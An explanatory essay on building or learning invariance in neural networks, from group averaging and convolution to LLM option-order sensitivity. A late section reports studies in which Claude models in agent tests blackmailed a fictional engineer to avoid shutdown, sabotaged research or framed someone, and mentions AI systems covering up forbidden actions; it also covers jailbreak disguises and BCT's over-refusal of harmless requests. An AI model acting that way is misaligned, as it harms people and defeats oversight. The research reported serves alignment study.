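F(hx) = (1/|G|) · Σ f(ghx)

= (1/|G|) · Σ f(gx) = F(x)

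The second line holds because, as *g* runs through the group, *gh* equals each element of the group exactly once. The sum therefore has the same terms in a different order. The proof does not depend on the weights of *f* or the data used to train them.

Take the group of four quarter turns, and suppose *f* scores how much a photograph looks like a stop sign.

| Photograph | Score as it arrives | After a 90° turn | After 180° | After 270° | Average |
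|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Already turned by 90° | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

When the photograph is turned sideways, *f*'s score falls from 0.9 to 0.2, but the average over all four rotations stays at 0.4. That average may be wrong for a stop sign, so engineers usually train the averaged network, which adjusts *f* until the average matches the label. The transformations must also form a complete group for the average to stay the same. Without the 270° turn, it would be 0.5 for the upright photograph and 0.23 for the sideways one.

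Averaging requires running *f* once for every transformation, which means four runs for quarter turns, 24 for the orders of four items, and more than two quintillion for the orders of 20. *Frame Averaging for Invariant and Equivariant Network Design* (2021) shows that averaging over a smaller set of transformations, chosen separately for each input, can be enough. The choice must be equivariant, meaning that transforming the input transforms the chosen set in the same way.

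### Sharing weights

A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position in an image. If an object moves, the filter's response moves with it, so the layer is equivariant to translation. Let A and B be two such layers and T a shift. Then

B(A(Tx)) = B(T(A(x))) = T(B(A(x)))

and the same holds for any number of layers. If the network ends by averaging the responses over all positions, the shift no longer matters and the output is invariant.

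The same approach works for rotations in three dimensions. A designer can store a network's internal features as 3D vectors and make each layer compute weighted sums of them. For any rotation R, vectors *u* and *v*, and weights *a* and *b*, R(au + bv) = aRu + bRv, so rotating before or after the layer gives the same result. The non-linear steps must also have this property. Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, points out that no optimiser can break this symmetry, because the network has it at every possible setting of the weights.

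### Moving each input to a standard position

*A Simple Strategy to Provable Invariance via Orbit Mapping* (2022) leaves the network *f* unchanged and adds a step *c* before it. This step converts every transformed version gx of an input x to the same version, so c(gx) = c(x) and therefore f(c(gx)) = f(c(x)). For quarter turns, *c* could rotate each photograph until its brightest corner is at the top left.

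This approach can also handle uniform dimming, which weight decay could not. Dimming scales the average brightness by the same factor as each pixel, so dividing each pixel by the average cancels that factor exactly. A road-sign classifier with this step would be invariant to uniform dimming even if trained only on daylight photographs. It could still fail on real night photographs, which differ from daylight ones in more than brightness.

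Standard positions can change abruptly. If two corners of a photograph are almost equally bright, a tiny change in the brightness of one can make *c* turn the whole picture. *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* (2024) proves that, for several common groups, no rule for choosing a standard position can always avoid such jumps. In its test of a published code library for 3D shapes, the library returned no valid number for a shape whose points all lay in the same direction. *When and How to Canonize* (2026) finds that these jumps make models generalise worse. It also proves a tighter limit on the gap between training and test error for orbit averaging than for standard positioning.

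### Training on a narrow range of orientations

Wang tested built-in symmetry in models that predict how an action will change a scene. The training scenes covered a limited range of orientations, such as 0° to 90° about one axis. Wang rotated held-out scenes to orientations outside that range and compared an equivariant model with a larger ordinary one trained without augmentation. The table shows error at unseen orientations divided by error at familiar ones. The first two rows use the worst unseen orientation, and the last uses an average over random rotations.

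| Scenes | Equivariant model | Ordinary model (median of five runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated block-pushing in 2D | 1.00 | 12.7 |
| Synthetic 3D point clouds | 1.00 | 17.2 |
| Recorded movements of a real robot arm | 1.00 | 11.4 |

The ratio of 1.00 follows from the design. Rotating a scene rotates both the equivariant model's prediction *p* and the correct answer *t*, and rotation preserves distances:

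‖Rp − Rt‖ = ‖p − t‖

As Wang notes, this is true at any weights, so measuring 1.00 only confirms that the code is correct. The ordinary model's failure is more informative because it wasn't guaranteed. The 2D comparison is somewhat weak, however, because the ordinary model's error in one run was already 1.14 at familiar orientations, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1. In a 3D run, its error rose from 0.307 to 5.28, so a model that had been useful became much worse than predicting no change.

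Wang also cautions that a model's error can be the same at every orientation and still be high. In one 3D setting, the equivariant model's error was about 0.43 at every orientation. That is lower than the error from predicting no change, but the model was still far from solving the task. At familiar orientations, the equivariant models had no consistent advantage.

Augmentation with the whole group of rotations brought the ordinary model's ratio down to between 1.06 and 1.46, which may be enough for many purposes. In *Equivariance by Local Canonicalization* (Gerhartz, Lippmann and Hamprecht, 2025), augmented models of molecules had lower error than exactly equivariant ones when training data were scarce, but the equivariant models improved faster as data increased. The equivariant models gave each atom its own coordinate axes, computed from the molecule's geometry. Very large models may also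 learn some symmetries without augmentation or built-in equivariance.

An invariance guaranteed for one component may not hold for the whole system. Wang used the 2D models to plan how to push a block to a target angle. With a planner that treated all directions alike, rotating the task made no measurable difference to the equivariant model's final error, while the ordinary model's error rose by 3.68° on average. Wang also tried a planner with asymmetries such as limiting actions to a square range instead of a circular one. With that planner, rotation changed the equivariant model's error by up to 34° on individual tasks, although the average change was close to zero.

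### Averaging over the wrong rotations

Adly's exploratory study *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate* (2026) tested whether any averaging of this kind helps or whether the designer must choose the right rotations. Adly trained small networks to classify points in a ring-shaped region where two classes alternate in a pattern that repeats *n* times per full turn. For *n* = 12, a network that averaged over the 12 correct rotations needed 400 training examples to reach 80% accuracy, and an unconstrained one needed 6,400.

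A control network averaged over the same number of rotations but spaced them at 0.7 times the correct angle. The number of examples required grew roughly as n^0.6 with the correct rotations, n^1.9 with no constraint and n^2.3 with the wrong rotations. The evidence that the wrong rotations did worse than the correct ones is fairly strong. The best estimate is that they also did worse than no constraint, but the confidence interval for that comparison includes no difference. The wrong rotations do not form a group, because their spacing does not divide a full turn evenly, so the control shows the effect of misplaced averaging rather than of exact invariance to a wrong transformation.

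Adly also trained an unconstrained network on all *n* rotated copies of each example. It never reached 80% accuracy for *n* ≥ 3 when it received only one copy of each test input. When it averaged its outputs over all the copies at test time, its accuracy was identical to the equivariant model's after every pass through the training data. They had to match because training had also averaged the outputs before computing the loss, which made the two procedures the same computation.

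The failure with single copies is weak evidence about ordinary augmentation. Ordinary augmentation computes a loss for each copy separately, whereas Adly's loss depended only on the average across copies, so the outputs for individual copies could be wrong if their errors cancelled. The training points also came from all angles, so the experiment measured how much data a built-in symmetry saves. Unlike Wang's experiment, it did not test whether a network can handle angles absent from training.

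### Convolutional networks and translation

Convolutional networks are not necessarily invariant to translation, though engineers have often described them as invariant by design. Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, tested seven such networks, including two that other researchers had modified to handle shifts better. They trained each network from scratch on small images placed at the left edge of a larger black canvas, then moved the same images around the canvas. All the networks reached at least 95% accuracy at the training position. At other positions, only DenseNet-121 was consistently accurate on most of the data sets, and two networks performed no better than chance.

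One reason is that convolution alone gives equivariance rather than invariance. Many networks pass the final grid of responses to a layer with separate weights for each position, and training at one position does little to adjust the weights for the others. Replacing the grid with its average over all positions gave two of the networks about 98% accuracy across the canvas. But ResNet-50 already averaged this way and still failed, and its accuracy varied across the canvas in a checkerboard pattern.

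Researchers generally attribute such patterns to downsampling, in which a layer keeps only some of its responses. *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) traces them to the layer's fixed sampling positions. For example, a layer might divide a row of six pixels into pairs and keep the larger value from each pair.

| Row of pixels | Larger value in each pair | Average |
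|---|---|---|
| 0 0 1 1 0 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1/3 |
| 0 0 0 1 1 0 (shifted by one) | 0, 1, 1 | 2/3 |
| 0 0 0 0 1 1 (shifted by two) | 0, 0, 1 | 1/3 |

Moving the object by one pixel doubles the average, and moving it by two restores the original value. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) found the same periodic pattern in real networks that ended with an average over positions. Their accuracy peaked when the shift was a multiple of the sampling step. Some newer designs guarantee equivariance to whole-pixel shifts, but *Translation-Equivariance of Normalization Layers and Aliasing in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) notes that this guarantee does not cover fractional-pixel shifts.

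### Symbols a learner has never met

Symmetry can also stop a learner from making a distinction it should make. Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2021), in *Invariance, encodings, and generalization*, consider someone who learns that the words AA, GG, LL and MM are good and that AG, LM, GL and MA are bad. Most people would then call YY good and YZ bad, but many neural networks cannot learn this from the same examples.

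Let D be the training data and L(D, w) the rating that a learner trained on D gives to the word *w*. Let τ be a change that swaps Y and Z when either is the second letter, so that it turns YY into YZ. The theorem has two conditions:

- τ(D) = D. This holds here because no training word contains Y or Z.
- L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w). If someone makes the swap in both the training data and the test word, the rating stays the same.

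Then

L(D, τ(w)) = L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w)

so the learner gives YY and YZ the same rating.

Whether the second condition holds depends on how the designer codes the letters. Suppose each letter has its own input, which is 1 when the letter is present and 0 otherwise. The inputs for Y and Z are then always zero in training, so in a standard network the weights on them differ only because of their random starting values, which come from the same distribution. Because the starting values are random, the theorem implies only that the ratings of YY and YZ have the same distribution across training runs. A single run may produce a higher rating for YY, but only by chance. Codes in which letters share active inputs can allow some generalisation.

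*Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (Mitchell and Bowers, 2021) shows that some convolutional networks can apply a rule to features they never met in training, which the psychologist Gary Marcus had long argued ordinary neural networks cannot do. In one test, networks learned to copy five-digit binary numbers. The training numbers were all even, so the last digit was always 0, and the test numbers were all odd. An unconstrained network copied 12% of the odd numbers correctly, while one that used the same weights at every digit position copied 100%.

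The other test used three-word sequences with the pattern ABA, such as "ga ti ga", or ABB, such as "ga ti ti". For each word in the vocabulary, the network received a record of the positions where it occurred, and it applied the same weights to every record. In "ga ti ga", the record for "ga" is 1, 0, 1. The record for "wo" in "wo fe wo" is the same, so the network could recognise the pattern even though "wo" never appeared in training. It classified all the sequences of new words correctly, compared with 45% for a network without shared weights.

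This is consistent with Brugiapaglia and colleagues' theorem, because the second condition no longer holds. Here, YY produces the record 1, 1, as AA does, while YZ produces the records 1, 0 and 0, 1, as AG does. The network is now symmetric to replacing one letter with another throughout a word, but not to changing only the second letter. Not every kind of weight sharing has this effect. The theorem also covers certain networks that share weights between the first and second letters but use separate weights for each letter of the alphabet, and these still cannot tell YY from YZ.

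The even numbers fit both the rule "copy every digit" and the rule "copy the first four digits, then write 0". The designer's choice of symmetry supplied the information needed to choose between them. The convolutional network copied every odd number perfectly, but it would have been wrong on every one if the second rule had been intended.

### The order of options

Language models face a similar problem with multiple-choice questions, where the order of the options usually should not affect the answer. In *Prism-1*, Teng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that shuffling the options once at random changed 11.9% of Gemma 4 12B's answers and 20.0% of Qwen3-8B's. After three rounds of training on shuffled lists, a shuffle still changed about 6% of answers.

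Each of the three constructions has a version for lists. An engineer can average or take a vote over all possible orders, but this takes 24 runs for four options. Teng and colleagues tested an average that takes only four runs, one for each order produced by repeatedly moving the first option to the end. The proof above guarantees invariance only to that kind of move, and other shuffles still changed 2.3% to 3.0% of answers.

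Sorting the options alphabetically always puts the same options in the same order, so shuffling them beforehand cannot change the answer. But sorting from Z to A instead of A to Z changed 7.2% of one model's answers and 8.5% of the other's. The models still depend on the order of the options, which sorting fixes by an arbitrary rule.

The remaining approach removes order from the computation. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and uses the same weights for each one. It gets their order from position numbers and from a rule that lets each token draw information only from earlier ones. In *Set-LLM*, Egressy and Stühmer (2025) started the position numbers of every option at the same value and stopped tokens in one option from drawing on another. They proved that the order of the options then cannot affect the output. They trained a small model, Gemma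 2B, on science questions with and without these changes. The ordinary version averaged 55.2% accuracy but answered only 23.7% of questions correctly under every order. The modified version scored 57.8% on both measures.

Teng and colleagues' own design, Prism-1, goes further by scoring each option without access to the others. Shuffling the options never changed its answers, and its accuracy was within one percentage point of that of an ordinary model with the same training. It would be poorly suited to options such as "none of the above", whose correctness depends on the other options.

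A mathematically proven invariance can fail on a real computer because computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, while adding 4 and 4 first gives 1,010. In *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models via Shared Positions*, Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026) applied a design like *Set-LLM* to LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. The share of questions that received the same answer under all 24 orders rose from 49.3% to 93.3% with 16-bit numbers and to 100% with more precise 32-bit numbers. Fixing the order of the additions also gave 100% with 16-bit numbers. Average accuracy stayed near 39% throughout.

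### When the designer cannot compute the change

These designs refute the strong form of the limit claim but not the weak form, because a designer had to choose the group. An algorithm can sometimes find the group instead. Wang describes one that makes small changes to inputs, queries an existing "teacher" model, and looks for changes that the teacher handles symmetrically. In that case, the outside information comes from the teacher's answers.

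*Training or Architecture?* (2021) shows that a network is invariant to a group of transformations if and only if it can be written as a function of the input's orbit, which is the set of inputs those transformations can produce from it. So a designer who knows that a feature is irrelevant still needs a way to compute, from a single input, either the orbit or something that is the same for every member of it. This is easy for quarter turns and for reorderings of a list of options.

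Guaranteeing invariance to backgrounds is much harder, because no formula turns a photograph of a bird in a forest into the photograph a camera would have taken of the same bird by a lake. An engineer could standardize the images by cutting out the bird and placing it on plain grey. But the result would be invariant only if the cutting-out worked equally well on every background, and that step usually relies on another trained model. Style poses the same problem, because no exact, reversible operation turns a photograph into a sketch.

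A single photograph of a 3D object may lack the information needed to tell it apart from other objects. Suppose one mug has a handle and another does not, but they look identical from the side opposite the handle. A classifier that was exactly invariant to viewpoint would give the same answer for every view of a given mug. Because the two mugs share a view, it would have to give both the same answer, even for photographs in which the handle is plainly visible.

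## Does an invariance shown for some cases carry over to the rest?

If a model has learned from squares and ellipses to ignore colour, but every heart in its training set was red, it may or may not ignore the colour of hearts. Perin and Deny (2025), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, compare this kind of problem to a child's experience of objects, since a child can turn toys around but sees heavy furniture from only a few sides.

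### A digit that never appears upright

Perin and Deny made eight copies of each MNIST image, rotated in steps of 45°. The training set included all eight orientations of nine of the digits, and every orientation except upright of the tenth. If the tenth digit was 5, for example, the network trained on tilted and upside-down 5s and was then tested on upright ones. If it had learned from the other nine digits that rotation does not change the label, it should have classified the upright 5s correctly.

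They left out each digit in turn and tested three kinds of network: a multilayer perceptron, in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer; a convolutional network; and a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and combines information from them. All three were about as accurate on new images in familiar orientations as on their training images, but considerably less accurate on the missing orientation. Networks sometimes start to generalise long after they have fitted their training data, but more than 1,000 passes through the data brought no improvement here.

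Using more orientations did help, and with enough of them the networks succeeded. This doesn't show that they had learned about rotation. The nearest training copy of an upright 5 is tilted by 45° with eight orientations, but by only 10° with 36. A network could recognise the upright 5 because it looks almost the same as the copy tilted by 10°.

### Similarity instead of symmetry

Perin and Deny explain these results with a theory of very wide networks. In the limit of infinite width, training a network is equivalent to kernel regression, which predicts the label of a new input from its similarity to each training example. The kernel k(x, x′) measures this similarity, depends on the architecture, and stays the same throughout training. So an upright 5 and a tilted 5 remain exactly as similar as they were at the start, however many other digits the network trains on.

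The simplest version of the problem has two digits, one labelled +1 and the other −1, with N orientations of each. Arrange the 2N images in a ring with alternating labels, and suppose that the similarity of two images depends only on how many steps apart they are. Let K be the table of all these similarities and *y* the list of labels. If we leave out image *i* and fit the others exactly, the error at *i* is

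(K⁻¹y)ᵢ / (K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ

The eigenvalues of K measure how strongly the similarities support each possible pattern around the ring, from slowly varying to rapidly alternating. The labels form the fastest pattern, +1, −1, +1, −1, so K⁻¹ simply multiplies them by 1/λ_N, where λ_N is the eigenvalue of that pattern. Each diagonal entry of K⁻¹ is the average of 1/λ over all the patterns. The size of the error is therefore

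error = (1/λ_N) / (average of 1/λ)

The prediction has the correct sign if the error is below 1.

With only two orientations, upright and upside down, we can work this out by hand. Let *a* be the similarity between the two orientations of one digit and *b* the similarity between images of different digits. Each image has a similarity of 1 to itself. The eigenvalues are 1 + a + 2b, 1 + a − 2b (which is λ_N), and 1 − a, which occurs twice.

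| Same digit, other orientation (*a*) | Different digit (*b*) | Error | Prediction when the correct answer is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.82 | −0.82 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, the missing image is more similar to the other digit than to its own upside-down copy, and the prediction is wrong. Making the digits more distinct corrects the prediction (second row). Making the copies of each digit more alike also corrects it (third row), and neighbouring copies become more alike when the data include more angles. In the last row, the kernel does not distinguish the orientations. As *a* approaches 1, 1/(1 − a) grows without limit, and the error shrinks to zero.

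Real digits do not form an even ring, so Perin and Deny averaged the similarities to make them fit one, a step they admit has no justification in advance. The formula still closely predicted the errors of the exact kernel method on randomly chosen pairs of digits, and roughly predicted those of ordinary finite-width networks. With 13 images of each digit, it no longer predicted the size of the errors well, but it still indicated which data sets would produce larger errors.

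A bias towards simple solutions does not necessarily carry an invariance over to new cases. Perin and Deny point out that research on this bias usually equates simplicity with smoothness, so that similar images get similar answers. An upside-down 4 may share more pixels with a 6 than with an upright 4, and a smooth function would then group it with the 6. The rule "rotation does not matter" is short, and they suggest that a learner that looked for the shortest description of its data might do better.

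Perin and Deny's conclusion that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning such symmetries is stronger than their evidence supports. Their theory assumes a fixed kernel, but many practical networks change their internal features substantially during training. They accept that these networks might learn a symmetry in some cases, and that other data sets or starting weights might give different results.

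### When convolution helps

A convolutional network that averages its responses over all positions belongs in the last row of the table when the change is a shift. Its kernel gives every shifted copy of an image the same similarity to any other image. When Perin and Deny left one position of a digit out of the training data, this network's error was zero to within numerical precision. A convolutional network with separate final weights for each position did not generalise well, which agrees with what Biscione and Bowers found when they moved images around a canvas.

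Averaging over positions does not guarantee invariance to rotation, but the same kind of network also had remarkably low errors on rotated pairs of digits. Perin and Deny have no full explanation. They speculate that small parts of a rotated digit, such as short pieces of stroke, resemble those of the original, and the network averages over such parts wherever they occur. A version whose filters did not overlap failed on some pairs. If the speculation is right, the invariance came from a default of the architecture that happened to suit the task, rather than from deliberate design or from anything the network inferred from the other digit.

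### Rare classes get less invariance

Networks also transfer invariance poorly when classes differ only in how much variation they contain. In *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) used Kuzushiji-49, a collection of handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes, reduced so that the largest class had 4,828 training images and the smallest had five. They randomly varied the rotation of every image in one version of the data, the background brightness in another, and the stroke thickness in a third.

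To measure invariance, they compared the probabilities P that a classifier assigned to the classes before and after a further random change from *x* to *x′*:

𝔼[ D_KL( P(· | x) ‖ P(· | x′) ) ]

Here D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If a classifier's probabilities for two classes went from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence would be 0.37.

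For all three kinds of change, classifiers were less invariant on smaller classes. Showing the rare classes more often in the later part of training only partly closed the gap, presumably because repeating five images adds no new rotations. Zhou and colleagues also gave every class the same number of original characters and varied only how many altered versions each class contained. Classifiers were still less invariant on classes with fewer altered versions, so the gap came mostly from differences in the variety of alterations.

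Even a network trained on every rotation of every class may not be invariant to rotation on inputs unlike its training data. Perin and Deny cite a 2023 analysis by Moskalev and colleagues, which found that networks trained on augmented data may lose equivariance on such inputs. A network can label every rotated digit correctly by learning separate features for each orientation, and those features need not respond consistently to rotated copies of something new.

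Averages over many networks are an exception. Perin and Deny cite two theoretical results from 2024 showing that if the training set contains every rotation of every image, the average of many networks with different random starts becomes equivariant, even on new kinds of input. The reasoning resembles the argument about the unseen letters Y and Z. Rotating a complete training set gives the same training set, so if the random starting weights favour no orientation, the average won't either. The argument fails if the upright 5s are left out, because rotating that training set produces a different one, in which the 5s are missing from another orientation.

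### Copying variation from the common classes

Zhou and colleagues proposed a remedy called generative invariance transfer. They first train an image generator on the whole data set to alter images, for instance by darkening the background. The generator does not receive class labels, which encourages it to learn changes that apply to every class. It then makes altered copies of images from the small classes, and the classifier trains on these copies with their original labels.

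The method typically altered half of each training batch and skipped classes above a chosen size, since errors in the generated images could do more harm than good where the classifier was already invariant. The generator produced varied backgrounds and stroke widths even for the smallest class. The method, combined with more frequent sampling of rare classes, raised average accuracy across classes on several standard datasets, including one of German traffic signs. Zhou and colleagues did not try it on rotation because they knew of no generator of this type that had learned to rotate images.

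This method takes its variation from the common classes, and a designer has to assume that the same variation leaves labels correct in the rare ones. For example, a generator that learned half turns from plain round road signs would turn a left arrow into a right arrow and keep the label "left". Similarly, a learner that became invariant to half turns on the other eight MNIST digits would be wrong to extend this to 6 and 9, because a half turn swaps them, and it could not discover this from the other eight.

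### From giving advice to taking action

Developers of language models face the same problem with contexts instead of classes. They can train a model to behave well in some situations but cannot train it in every situation where people will use it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studies a failure of this kind in Anthropic's Claude models. Almost all of the Claude 4 models' training against harmful behaviour used ordinary chats. In tests where a model worked as an agent, using tools such as email to pursue a goal, it sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down.

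The researchers also trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several other training sets. In three kinds of test, the model could commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table shows how often, on average, it took a harmful option.

| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the tests, with harmful responses removed | 30 million | 15% |
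| Similar dilemmas, with responses that discuss the ethical reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | close to zero |

In the advice data, a user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the model advised the user on what to do. The model faced no dilemma of its own and used no tools. Yet training on this data worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about dilemmas resembling the tests.

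Training on dilemmas like those in the tests also did not reduce misbehaviour in automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice did best overall in the audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, had been trained on artificial dilemmas. It almost never committed blackmail in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

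The advice differed from the artificial dilemmas in the quality of its responses as well as in its subject, so distance from the tests cannot by itself explain why the advice worked. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit its constitution, a document in which Anthropic describes how the model should behave and why. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, the model still made harmful choices 19% of the time, little better than with no further training. They think the explanations taught principles that apply in many situations, but acknowledge that they do not fully understand why their methods work.

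Other experiments varied features that should not affect an ethical choice. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more when the instructions gave the AI a name other than Claude. The name had presumably been almost constant in its safety training, so the good behaviour had become partly tied to it. In another experiment, the researchers added tool descriptions to ordinary chat training and made the instructions more varied. None of the tasks needed the tools, but harmful choices in the agent tests fell faster than with the original chats. As with the randomised coins in CoinRun, varying an irrelevant feature helped training generalise.

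Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is less encouraging about the same company's models. Lindsey writes that alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions incidents in which Claude and other AI systems directed cyberattacks at real people and systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. The advice result is compatible with this account, since Kutasov and colleagues found it only after trying many training sets, several of which transferred badly.

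How long such gains last is also unclear. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of training on documents about the constitution survived later reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), but that later training also targeted harmful behaviour. In a separate project on automated fixes for ten alignment failures, Anthropic did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

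Audits cover a limited set of situations, so good results in them may not carry over to ordinary use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a comparison of artificial tests with similar cases from real use, for models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in the tests, so their behaviour was not invariant to the setting. The tests were still informative, because models that scored better on them also tended to do better in real use.

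### Training on pairs of prompts

Developers can train a model on pairs that differ only in the feature to ignore, rather than rely on it to infer the invariance from labelled examples. Perin and Deny note that vision methods of this type, which learn from paired views of an object, can apply what they learn about rotation to new kinds of object to some degree.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to two failures of language models. A sycophantic model changes its answer to agree with the user. A jailbreak disguises a harmful request, for example as part of a role-play, so that the model answers when it would normally refuse. In both cases, the model responds well to a clean prompt and badly to a wrapped one, which contains the same request plus text that should make no difference.

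Their simpler method records the model's response *y* to the clean prompt and then trains the model to give that response to the wrapped one, by minimising

−log P(y | wrapped prompt)

This is a form of augmentation in which the model supplies its own labels. Chua and colleagues had introduced it earlier under the name bias-augmented consistency training, or BCT. A second method, activation consistency training (ACT), compares the model's internal activations *h* and minimises the average of

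‖h(wrapped) − h₀(clean)‖²

over the model's layers and the words that end both prompts. The subscript marks activations from the model before this training.

To check that matching activations could work, Irpan and colleagues first copied activations from the clean prompt to the wrapped one in a small model, Gemma 2 2B. The model then resisted a user's wrong suggestion on 86% of questions, up from 49%. Copying them at a single layer raised the figure only to 65%.

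Both training methods then reduced sycophancy on exam questions that did not appear in training, without lowering accuracy on the unaltered questions. The invariance carried over to new questions, but it is less clear whether the models had learned to ignore the user's suggestion or to avoid the suggested answer. The user always preferred an incorrect answer in the training prompts, so both rules would have fitted most of the examples equally well. The tests also used wrong suggestions, so both rules would have scored well. Prompts in which the user suggests the right answer could distinguish the two rules.

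BCT reduced the success rate of jailbreaks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9% on one set of harmful requests. The tests included both familiar and unfamiliar disguises, so they did not just repeat the training prompts. BCT also made the model refuse more harmless requests. The table gives averages over two sets of attacks and two sets of harmless requests that looked harmful.

| Training method | Successful attacks | Harmless requests answered |
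|---|---|---|
| ACT | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| BCT | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

The training data may explain the extra refusals. Irpan and colleagues kept only examples in which the model refused the clean request and complied with the disguised one, so nearly every response that BCT taught was a refusal. A model could have fitted those examples by refusing everything, whereas no single response would have fitted the exam questions, which had many different answers. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would reduce the problem. Because they tested only 191 harmless requests, the difference between ACT and BCT is uncertain even before accounting for variation in the model's responses.

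Later work has extended the approach. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) introduces two more training methods and tests them on four more kinds of failure, where they perform about as well as earlier methods or better. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes jailbreaking as a failure of invariance. Its experiment used 100 harmful requests for training and 100 different ones for testing, all disguised in the same format. Success on such a test would show that the invariance extends to new requests, but not that it extends to new kinds of disguise.

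Consistency training relies on people to specify which features are irrelevant. They choose the clean prompts, decide how to alter them and filter out cases in which the model's original response was bad. Irpan and colleagues point out that without this filter, the method could make a model consistently unsafe.

A model's answers can also depend on something its developers did not think to vary. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, studied models that check whether another model's response breaks a rule. One response told a user that melatonin was generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks, without recommending a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but found no violation when it checked a long list of rules that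 included the same one.

Almost all such inconsistencies were toward leniency, and they became more common as the list grew. Liao and colleagues believe that current training contributes to the problem because developers typically reward a model for following one rule at a time, so the number of accompanying rules barely varies during training. Asking the models to reason in a structured way did not reliably help, but further training and clearer rules did.

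### Did pretraining already supply the link?

In Perin and Deny's theory, an invariance carries over when the network's kernel already makes the new case similar enough to the right training examples. Their networks started from random weights, so that similarity came entirely from the architecture and the pixels. A language model, however, is pretrained before alignment training on a large body of text in which people both give advice about dilemmas and act in them, so its internal features may already connect advising with acting. The kernel theory does not strictly apply to such a model, but it suggests why a few million tokens of advice could change what the model does as an agent, while training on nine fully rotated digits helped so little with rotations of the tenth.

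Some evidence supports this explanation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared the neurons of language models before and after further training on narrow behaviours, and report that the training reused functions the neurons had acquired in pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that pretraining can also supply the wrong link. They think that when safety training does not cover a situation, the model falls back on what it learned from pretraining text, including science fiction in which AIs behave badly.

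To test this, researchers trained a pretrained model on 14 million tokens of new stories about AIs that behaved well, then gave it general chat training. The stories did not focus on blackmail or the other tests, but the model made significantly fewer harmful choices than a model trained without them. A larger collection of stories and documents about the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

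However, pretraining cannot be the whole explanation. Every version of Claude Sonnet 4 in the experiments with advice and artificial dilemmas had the same pretraining, but some training sets left the rate of harmful choices near 20% and others brought it close to zero. If pretraining had already connected advice with action, the further training still had to use that connection, which advice rewritten to fit the constitution did and the same kind of advice without the rewriting mostly did not.

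## Do scale and broad pretraining make built-in invariance unnecessary?

If pretraining can connect giving advice with taking action, it might also supply invariances that engineers would otherwise build in by hand. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat systems built around human knowledge. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (Creed, Rein and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this argument with the reply that symmetries in physics are facts about the world, so a designer loses nothing by assuming them.

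The case for learning from data is strongest when the data are broad. A billion photographs from the web probably include road signs that are tilted, dark or half hidden, so nobody has to list those changes in advance. Learning also works for features such as style and background, whose transformations nobody can write down. AlphaFold 3, a leading model of protein structure, relies on augmentation instead of built-in rotational symmetry.

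Scale could make built-in invariance unnecessary in two ways. A large training set may contain variation that a small one lacks, or a large model may learn to ignore features that never varied in its training data. Only the second would count against the limit claim.

### When built-in symmetry costs too much

The best measurements come from atomic force models. These networks take the types and positions of a set of atoms and predict their energy and the force on each atom, replacing slow quantum-mechanical calculations. The underlying physics has exact rotational symmetry, training data are plentiful, and researchers have built competitive models with and without built-in symmetry.

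Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties*, give a good reason to leave out built-in invariance. Equivariant networks usually describe an atom's surroundings with angular patterns of increasing order, where higher orders capture finer detail. In a simple implementation, the computation needed to combine these patterns grows as the sixth power of the highest order, so designers rarely go beyond order 4, even though some properties need order 6.

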